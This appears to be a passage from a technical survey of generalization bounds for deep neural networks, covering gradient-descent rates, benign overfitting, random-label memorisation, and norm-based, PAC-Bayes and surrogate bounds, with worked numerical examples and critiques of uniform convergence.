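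The resulting rate is $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ times $(\log n)^{4dL+3}$. Two earlier results for parallel networks, by Kohler for gradient descent and by Kohler and Krzyżak for stochastic gradient descent, had an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent instead of a logarithmic factor. If the inputs lie within a shrinking distance of a surface of dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the exponent, because only about $(1/h)^{d^*}$ cubes of side $h$ meet the surface. For inputs with 10 coordinates near a two-dimensional surface and $p = 1$, halving the error takes 4 times as much data instead of 64 times as much.

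Even with one input and $p = 1$, the width has to grow faster than $n^{26}$, which is $10^{52}$ at $n = 100$. With 10 inputs, the smallest depth allowed is four layers and $r$ is at least 484, so the width must be about $n$ to the power of 40 billion. The logarithm in the rate is then raised to the power 163.

Kohler and colleagues fitted a pruned network with four layers of 2,000 units to 100 noisy observations of a function of one variable. At the higher of their two noise levels, the median squared error over 50 repetitions was 0.0086. Standard fully connected networks with one, three and five hidden layers had errors between 0.0136 and 0.0199, and a smoothing spline had an error of 0.0076. The point at which training stops acts as a smoothing parameter. When they varied only the total step length, the error was 0.0095 for a total of 0.1, 0.0065 for 0.5 and 0.0086 for 1.

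### One network without pruning

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, analyse a single unpruned, fully connected network. Its activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, is bounded and twice differentiable with bounded derivatives. The output weights stay at their random initial values, and gradient descent with a constant step size trains all the others.

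Their proof compares the network with a *kernel method*, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to the weights at the start of training. As the width grows, this similarity function approaches a fixed limit, the neural tangent kernel.

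Two numbers determine the rate. The capacity $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is small if a few directions carry most of the kernel's variation. The source exponent $a > 0$ is large if the target lies mostly in those directions, so it measures smoothness relative to the kernel and does not count derivatives. If $2a + \gamma > 1$, the results are, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the depth:

| | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
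|---|---|---|
| Steps | $n^{1/(2a+\gamma)}$ | $n^{(2a+1)/(2a+\gamma)}$ |
| Width | $d\,n^{(2a+4)/(2a+\gamma)}$ | $d\,n^{(2a+5)/(2a+\gamma)}$ |
| Excess risk | $n^{-2a/(2a+\gamma)}$ | $n^{-2a/(2a+\gamma)}$ |

The rate is minimax for this type of target. With $a = 1/2$, $\gamma = 1$ and 10,000 observations, gradient descent takes about 100 steps over the whole sample, and stochastic gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps with one observation each. Gradient descent needs a width of order $10^{10}d$, which is too large to be practical but far below what Kohler and colleagues require.

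Here too the weights move little. With step size $\eta$, their squared distance from the start after $k$ steps is at most $4\eta k$. Zhou and colleagues use this to show that the network remains almost linear in its weights, so its predictions differ from those of the kernel method by a squared distance of order $(\eta T)^4/m$ after $T$ steps at width $m$, again ignoring logarithms and the factors for depth and dimension. A known theorem about the kernel method then bounds the statistical error, and the proof contains no cover of the network class. In their experiments with widths from 64 to 512, the difference between the network and the kernel method shrank as the width grew.

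A network that stays this close to its linear approximation keeps essentially the same features it had at its random starting point. Neither this theorem nor the one for pruned networks gives the faster rates for compositions. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem does, but for an estimator that searches over all sparse networks, and no theorem cited here shows that gradient descent finds one.

### Networks that fit the noise

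Both gradient-descent theorems apply to training that is stopped early. In practice, very large networks are often trained until they fit the sample perfectly, or *interpolate* it, and many of them still predict well. The rates for empirical minimisers do not apply to these networks, even though their optimisation gap is zero, because those rates hold for classes that are too small to interpolate noisy data.

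*Over-parametrized deep neural networks minimizing the empirical risk do not generalize well* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2021) shows that very wide networks can almost minimise the empirical risk and still miss the optimal rate. For general input distributions, interpolating estimates can be inconsistent, meaning that their error does not go to zero as the sample grows. For example, suppose $f_0 = 0$, the noise has variance 1, and the inputs are uniform on $n$ distinct points. Any function that minimises the empirical risk equals the average of the observed responses at each sampled point. Most of these points occur only once or twice, so the averages are noisy. The excess risk is at least about 0.48 for every large $n$, whatever values the function takes at the other points.

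When the inputs have a density, the excess risk depends on what the fitted function does between the observations. With one input variable, a ReLU network can join neighbouring observations by straight lines. At a fraction $t$ of the way between two neighbours, the error of this function has variance $(1-t)^2 + t^2$, which averages to 2/3, so the excess risk stays at 2/3 for every sample size. A function that follows a smooth curve and leaves it only in very narrow spikes at the observations would have a much lower excess risk.

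Interpolation is harmless if the data have no noise. With noise, the best-understood case is linear regression with more coefficients than observations. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler show in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020) that the error of the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients goes to zero if the number of important directions in the inputs and the total variance of the inputs are both small compared with $n$, and the number of unimportant directions is large compared with $n$.

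For example, take 1,000 observations with 10 important features of variance 1 and 100,000 unimportant ones of variance 0.0001, all independent. The solution uses the unimportant features to fit nearly all of the noise. At a new input these features contribute an error of about $1{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.01$, because the noise is spread over so many of them. Estimating the 10 important coefficients contributes another $10/1{,}000 = 0.01$. The unimportant features also shrink these coefficients by about 1%, as a mild penalty would.

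The covering bound is vacuous for any class that can interpolate noisy data, whether or not the interpolating network predicts well. If a network interpolates the sample, its squared distance from $f_0$ at the sample inputs averages 1, and its noise term $\frac2n\sum_i\varepsilon_i\hat f(X_i)$ averages 2. By Step II of the complete proof, the metric entropy of the class is then at least about $n/3$. The stochastic part of the bound is therefore at least $72 \cdot \frac13 F^2 = 24F^2$, while the excess risk never exceeds $4F^2$.

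## How large the bound is for real networks

The bound for the running example, which has 150 parameters, falls below its trivial value at about 300,000 observations. Networks in practical use are much larger, and many have more parameters than observations. Schmidt-Hieber gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters that was fitted to 1.2 million images.

### A network with AlexNet's number of parameters

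AlexNet is a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at many positions in the image, so it does not belong to the class in Lemma 5. For an order-of-magnitude calculation, we can replace it with a dense network that has 2,928 inputs, seven hidden layers of 2,928 units and one output. This network also has about 60 million parameters. As in the running example, take $F = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 1/n$, a true function inside the class and exact minimisation. Then

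$$\log V = 8\log 2{,}929 + \log 2 \approx 64.6,$$

$$\log\mathcal N \;\le\; 6\times10^7\,\big(\log(2\cdot 8\cdot n) + 2\log V\big) \approx 6\times10^7 \times 146 \approx 8.76\times10^9,$$

$$4\cdot\frac{18\log\mathcal N}{n} \approx \frac{72\times 8.76\times10^9}{1.2\times10^6} \approx 525{,}000 .$$

The bound is about 525,000 times the trivial value of 1, so it is uninformative. It would fall below 1 with about 690 billion images.

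Better constants do not help much. The sharper version of the complete bound, with a plain grid on the weights, gives about 78,000. Accounting for rescaling symmetries removes fewer than one parameter in a thousand. Even the ratio of parameters to observations, with no constant or logarithm, is 50. A bound proportional to the number of parameters is therefore vacuous for any network with more parameters than observations.

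### Networks that fit random labels

Perhaps the number of parameters overstates what such networks can do in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers on data with random labels. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 categories, and gave each image a category drawn at random. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings. These are the results without explicit regularisation, such as penalties on large weights:

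| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. With dropout and weight decay, two common regularisers, it still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

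The covering number of a class does not depend on the labels, so the slow-rate bound on the gap between test error and training error is the same for true and random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, so a valid bound must be at least about 90 points for the true labels too, where the gap is only 14 points. Because the networks can match almost any pattern of random signs, the Rademacher complexity in the symmetrisation inequality is close to its largest possible value.

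Even a fairly small network can memorise labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any $n$ responses at any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. Some direction gives all the inputs different projections, so they can be sorted by projection. The $j$-th hidden unit has a threshold just below the $j$-th projection, so it responds only to that input and later ones. The output weights can then be set in order, each fitting its own response without changing the earlier ones. For their CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 coordinates, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

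The experiment shows that the training algorithm can reach more than a small, simple part of the class. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, an algorithm that could reach only simple functions would have a high training error on random labels, and the error was almost zero. The algorithm may still find simple functions when the labels have a simple pattern and complicated ones when they do not. In that case, a useful bound has to depend on the function that training found.

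### Covers based on the size of the weights

One way to do this is to measure the size of the trained weights instead of counting them. A linear function $w \cdot x$ shows how a cover can ignore the number of weights. Suppose that the $d$ inputs lie in $[-1,1]$ and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Draw $k$ coordinates at random, the $i$-th with probability $|w_i|$, and average the corresponding $x_i$ with the signs of their weights. (With any leftover probability, draw zero.) This average has mean $w\cdot x$ and variance at most $1/k$, so some average of $k$ terms is within $1/\sqrt k$ of $w \cdot x$ in root mean square over the sample. There are at most $(2d+1)^k$ such averages, which gives

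$$\log\mathcal N(\delta) \;\le\; \Big\lceil\frac{1}{\delta^2}\Big\rceil \log(2d+1).$$

For a million weights and $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 1,450. A grid with only two values per weight would give 690,000. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm, but the dependence on $\delta$ is now $1/\delta^2$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended this idea to deep networks in 2017, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Their bound concerns the *margin* of a classifier, which is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. Apart from logarithmic factors, the test error is at most the share of training points with margin below $\gamma$, plus a constant times

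$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k}\|W_k\|\;\Big(\sum_k \Big(\frac{\|W_k - Z_k\|_{2,1}}{\|W_k\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest length of an input, and $Z_k$ is a matrix chosen before training, usually the initial weights. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the units' weight vectors. The product of spectral norms arises in the same way as in the perturbation bound for the grid, and it grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 3 give a product of 59,049.

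This quantity is enormous for trained networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* reports values between $2\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$ for networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Their test and training errors differed by about two percentage points.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the bound can grow with the sample size, which is a more basic problem. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on $n$ MNIST images, for different values of $n$, with one image per gradient step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bound grew as $n^{0.68}$. Using four times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 1.8 and raised the bound by a factor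 of 2.6. The bound grew because the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

Smaller norms do not always mean smaller errors, even in linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to MNIST and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

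### Covers around the initial weights

Trained weights often stay fairly close to their starting values, so a cover only has to include the networks within that distance. Long and Sedghi used this fact in 2020 for fully connected and convolutional networks without shifts. Deng and colleagues list Long and Sedghi's cover among those whose exponent is still the number of parameters.

A short calculation shows what the distance changes. Suppose that the inputs have length at most 1, every initial matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and the spectral norms of the changes during training add up to at most $\beta$. The product of the trained matrices' norms is then at most $e^\beta$, however deep the network is. Changing the weights by a total of $\eta$ therefore moves the output by at most $e^\beta\eta$. A ball of radius $\beta$ in a space with $S$ dimensions has a cover of radius $\eta \le \beta$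 with at most $(3\beta/\eta)^S$ centres, so

$$\log\mathcal N(\delta) \;\le\; S\Big(\beta + \log\frac{3\beta}{\delta}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 5$ and $\delta = 1/n$, the network of AlexNet's size would have a metric entropy of 22 per parameter instead of 146. With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million images, $\log\mathcal N/n$ would still be about 1,100.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, the Euclidean distance from the initial weights also grew with the sample size $n$, at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The distance between two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples grew in a similar way, which suggests that measuring distance from a different centre would not avoid this growth.

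### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound behind a cover gives each of the $N$ centres the same share $\alpha/N$ of the allowed failure probability $\alpha$. Nothing requires equal shares. Choose a probability $\pi(f)$ for each function on a countable list before seeing the data, and give $f$ the share $\alpha\,\pi(f)$. For losses in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality then shows that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every function on the list satisfies

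$$\mathcal L(f) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi(f)) + \log(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

With equal probabilities, $\log(1/\pi(f))$ is the metric entropy. Unequal probabilities give a smaller bound for functions that seemed plausible in advance and a larger one for all others. If a code fixed in advance stores a function in $b$ bits, we can set $\pi(f) = 2^{-b}$. To bound the gap by 0.5, a classifier trained on 1.2 million images would have to fit in about 108 kilobytes. For 60 million parameters, that is 0.014 bits per parameter. A gap of 0.1 would require about 4 kilobytes.

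PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a network with random weights, drawn from a distribution $\rho$ that may depend on the data. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\rho\,\mathcal L \;\le\; \mathbb E_\rho\,\widehat{\mathcal L}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(2\sqrt n/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is small if $\rho$ is spread out over a region that has reasonable probability under the prior $\pi$. A network that still works after large random changes to its weights therefore gets a good bound.

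Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous result for a modern network this way in 2017. They searched for the $\rho$ that minimised a version of this bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the error bound was about 16%, and the random network's test error was about 3%.

Later work has bounded the error of much larger networks, but Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that most non-vacuous bounds apply to a randomised or compressed version of the trained network. For example, one bound for the language model LLaMA2 holds for a version that stores each weight in 2 bits, and the original may behave differently.

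*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate, a second model whose error is easier to bound. A classifier can be wrong only where its surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate does not require labels.

For language models, the loss is usually the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word), and uniform guessing over the vocabulary sets the trivial value. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the entries of a sparse dictionary of features that a model uses. All losses in this table are in bits per token:

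| Model | Calibration samples | Loss on the sample | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

With 200,000 samples, both bounds are non-vacuous but about twice the measured loss. GPT-2 Small's loss is 8.25 bits better than guessing, and the bound guarantees 0.78 bits of that improvement. The larger model has the better bound, which could not happen if the bound were based on parameter count alone.

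The prior matters most when the sample is small. If a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is chosen for a fixed language model using 100 labelled examples, a uniform prior over prompts makes $\log(1/\pi)$ equal to 230 and the bound on the gap 1.08, which is vacuous. If the prior is instead a language model that gives the chosen prompt's tokens an average log probability of $-3$, $\log(1/\pi)$ is 60 and the bound is 0.56. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues for informative priors of this general kind for choosing prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks non-vacuous bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

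Testing a network on new data is enough to estimate its error. With the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the true error is at most 0.55 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. A bound computed from the training data is useful instead for explaining why the training error was a good guide to the true error.

### A dimension for each trained network

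*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* combines priors with covers. Its basic quantity is $\log(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))$, where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the set of functions within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$. Using a whole ball lets the prior be continuous. Apart from a confidence term and a constant, the gap for losses in $[0,1]$ is at most

$$\inf_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))}{n}}\Big\}$$

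for all $f$ at once. If $\pi$ is uniform over the centres of a cover, every ball contains at least one centre, and the familiar metric entropy returns. The covering number is, up to constants, what the best prior gives for the worst function in the class, so a particular function can do much better.

To apply this to networks, the proof compares two weight settings layer by layer, as in the perturbation bound for the grid. It writes the change caused by layer $l$ as $(W_l' - W_l)$ applied to the outputs of the layer below in the *trained* network. If those outputs lie close to an $r$-dimensional subspace for all inputs, only the part of the weight change inside this subspace matters. A layer with $d_{l-1}$ inputs and $d_l$ units then has about $r\,d_l$ relevant weights. But the prior cannot depend on the data, so it also has to cover the possible subspaces, which takes about $r\,d_{l-1}$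 more numbers. The result is roughly

$$\mathcal L(f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_l (d_l + d_{l-1})\,r_l}\,,$$

where $r_l$ is an *effective dimension*, a count of directions weighted by the logarithm of their strength. The paper calls the sum the Riemannian dimension. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights, but if its inputs use only 15 directions, it contributes about 123,000 times a logarithm.

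The experiments measured this sum for fully connected networks on MNIST, with hidden widths from 64 to 4,096, and for residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Dimension divided by $n$ | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 1,070 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 800 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 176 | 7.5 |
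| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 52 | 5.8 |

The dimension falls as the networks grow, whereas the VC dimension rises steeply. In the widest MNIST network, the deeper layers used between 12 and 59 of their 4,096 directions. During training, the dimension dropped by orders of magnitude.

But the bound is still vacuous, because the square root of 52 is about 7 and the gap in error rates cannot exceed 1. In three of the four rows the dimension is also larger than the number of parameters. On MNIST the dimension fell steadily as the width increased, while the gap moved up and down between 1.6 and 2.15 points, so the dimension did not predict how the gap differed between those networks.

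The measurements fall short of a guarantee for two further reasons. First, the theorem that uses only the observed sample assumes that the trained features of new inputs occupy nearly the same subspaces as those of the training inputs, and the paper leaves proving this as an open problem. Second, the experiments replace each layer's true influence on the output with the product of the later matrices' spectral norms. This product may be much too low in a residual network, where signals can bypass a block whose weights are small. That could explain why ResNet-110 has a measured effective rank of 0 out of 3,072 at its input layer. Taken literally, a rank of 0 would mean that no permitted change to the first layer noticeably affects the output.

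### Accurate classifiers with a vacuous uniform bound

All the uniform bounds so far might use classes that are too large. Nagarajan and Kolter tested the limit of uniform bounds by shrinking the class as far as possible, to the classifiers that training produces.

Their main example is linear. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has a signal part $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ independent normal coordinates of variance $32/D$. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

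$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i} .$$

The classifier predicts the sign of the score $w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$. We multiply the score by the label, so a positive value means a correct prediction. The signal part always contributes $4n\|u\|^2 = 4$. For a new input, the noise part contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With $D = 1{,}000n$ this is about 1, and the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. For a training input, the noise part contributes about 32 because $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, so the score is about 36.

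Let $S'$ be the training sample $S$ with the sign of every noise part reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier's scores on $S'$ are about $4 - 32 = -28$, so it gets every example wrong. But $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$, because the normal distribution is symmetric.

A two-sided uniform bound limits $|\mathcal L(f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)|$ for every classifier in the class, on all samples outside an exceptional set of probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le 1/4$, then $S$ and $S'$ both lie outside this set with probability at least 1/2. The class contains the classifier trained on $S$, which has almost no error on new inputs but an error of 1 on $S'$. The bound must therefore be almost 1, even though every classifier in the class has an arbitrarily small test error when $D$ is large enough.

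The usual margin bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The weights have length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is 36, so the bound is a constant times $5.7\cdot 6\sqrt n/(36\sqrt n) \approx 0.94$ for every sample size $n$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale and has tiny irregularities near the training points. The irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make a uniform bound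 too large to be useful.

### What this means for one-sided Bernstein bounds

In the example, the error on $S'$ is far higher than the error on new inputs. A guarantee for new inputs only has to rule out the opposite case, where the error on new inputs is far higher, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that their theorem does not apply to such one-sided bounds. The fast-rate argument is also one-sided, because the rearrangement by Jiao and colleagues needs only an upper bound on the expected supremum of $\mathcal L(f) + \mathcal L(f^*) - 2\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)$ over the class. In the example, $\mathcal L(f^*) = 0$ and every reachable classifier has a tiny risk, so this supremum is tiny.

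The difficulty returns when we try to prove it with a cover, because Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities control both tails for each centre. A class with a small cover would therefore have a good two-sided bound as well, and the example excludes that. To put a number on this, use a version of the 0–1 loss that changes gradually with the margin, to which the theorem also applies, and cover the losses at resolution $\delta$. By the union bound, the largest two-sided deviation is at most $\sqrt{\log(8\mathcal N)/(2n)} + 2\delta$ with probability 3/4. Since it must be almost 1, $\delta = 0.1$ gives

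$$\log\mathcal N \;\gtrsim\; 2n\,(1 - 0.2)^2 \approx 1.28\,n .$$

The fast-rate bound multiplies $\log\mathcal N/n$ by $2\nu + 8M/3$. The excess loss here lies between 0 and 1, so this factor is $14/3$ and the product is about 6. A coarser cover reduces the entropy, but the sum of the entropy term and the resolution term $3\delta$ never falls below 1. So the covering proof cannot establish the one-sided inequality, although it is true in this example.

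*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that one-sided uniform bounds also fail under the slightly stronger requirement that the same bound work for a whole set of distributions, for example for every direction of the signal, since nobody knows the direction in advance. With the numbers above, a classifier trained on a sample with the same noise and labels as $S$, but with $-u$ in place of $u$, scores $-4 + 32 = 28$ on $S$, so its training error on $S$ is zero. On new inputs from the original distribution it scores about $-4$ and is almost always wrong. A class that works for both $u$ and $-u$ has to contain this classifier, so no useful one-sided bound can hold for that class.

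### Replies to the example

Since training does not usually return the reversed classifier, a proof needs some property that excludes it. Glasgow and colleagues use the margin. When $D$ is much larger than $n$, the largest possible margin on $S$ for a classifier with weights of length 1 is $6/\sqrt n$, and the trained classifier reaches it. The reversed classifier reaches 78% of that maximum and is nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the noise reaches $\sqrt{32/36}$, or 94%, of the maximum and is no more accurate than chance. Any classifier with a margin above 94% of the maximum must use the signal in the right direction.

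Their theorems prove this kind of threshold for a similar linear problem and for a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function. The theorems require the number of dimensions to be at least a constant multiple of the number of observations. The usual margin bounds cannot reproduce such a sharp change because they get worse gradually as the margin shrinks.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a surrogate $g$ instead of the trained predictor $\hat f$:

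$$\mathcal L(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) = \big[\mathcal L(\hat f) - \mathcal L(g)\big] + \big[\mathcal L(g) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(g)\big] + \big[\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(g) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f)\big].$$

In the linear example, $g$ could be the classifier with $w_2$ set to zero, which has few parameters, so the middle bracket is easy to bound. The first bracket is the tiny probability that the noise outweighs the signal on a new input, which we can calculate directly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier non-vacuous bounds may have succeeded for a similar reason, because compressing or randomising a network suppresses the part that memorises noise. They do not think a bound for the modified network explains the original. The decomposition connects the errors of the two networks, but the first bracket needs its own argument for each problem, and nobody has a general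 one for deep networks.

Negrea and colleagues also study linear regression with more coefficients than observations, where the smallest-norm interpolating solution can be nearly optimal. They prove that no class containing this solution with probability above 2/3 has a two-sided uniform bound that tends to $1.5\sigma^2$ or less, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, although the actual gap tends to $\sigma^2$. Their surrogate is the interpolating solution for the same inputs with noise-free responses.

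A third reply restricts the uniform bound to functions that fit the sample perfectly and have a small norm. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) shows that such a bound explains benign overfitting in linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The bound is one-sided because the training error is zero. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) extends it to functions with any training error.

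Like the fast-rate bounds from Bernstein's inequality, their bound permits a deviation that shrinks with the error. Its constants, however, have to be exact. An interpolating solution has zero training error, so the complexity term must account for its whole risk, which is at least $\sigma^2$. If the proof loses a factor of 2, the bound tends to $2\sigma^2$ when the true risk tends to $\sigma^2$, so the guaranteed excess risk stays at $\sigma^2$ however large the sample. For this reason, Zhou, Koehler and colleagues remove the unspecified constant and the logarithm from earlier versions. The covering proofs in the previous sections lose factors of 70 or more at this point.
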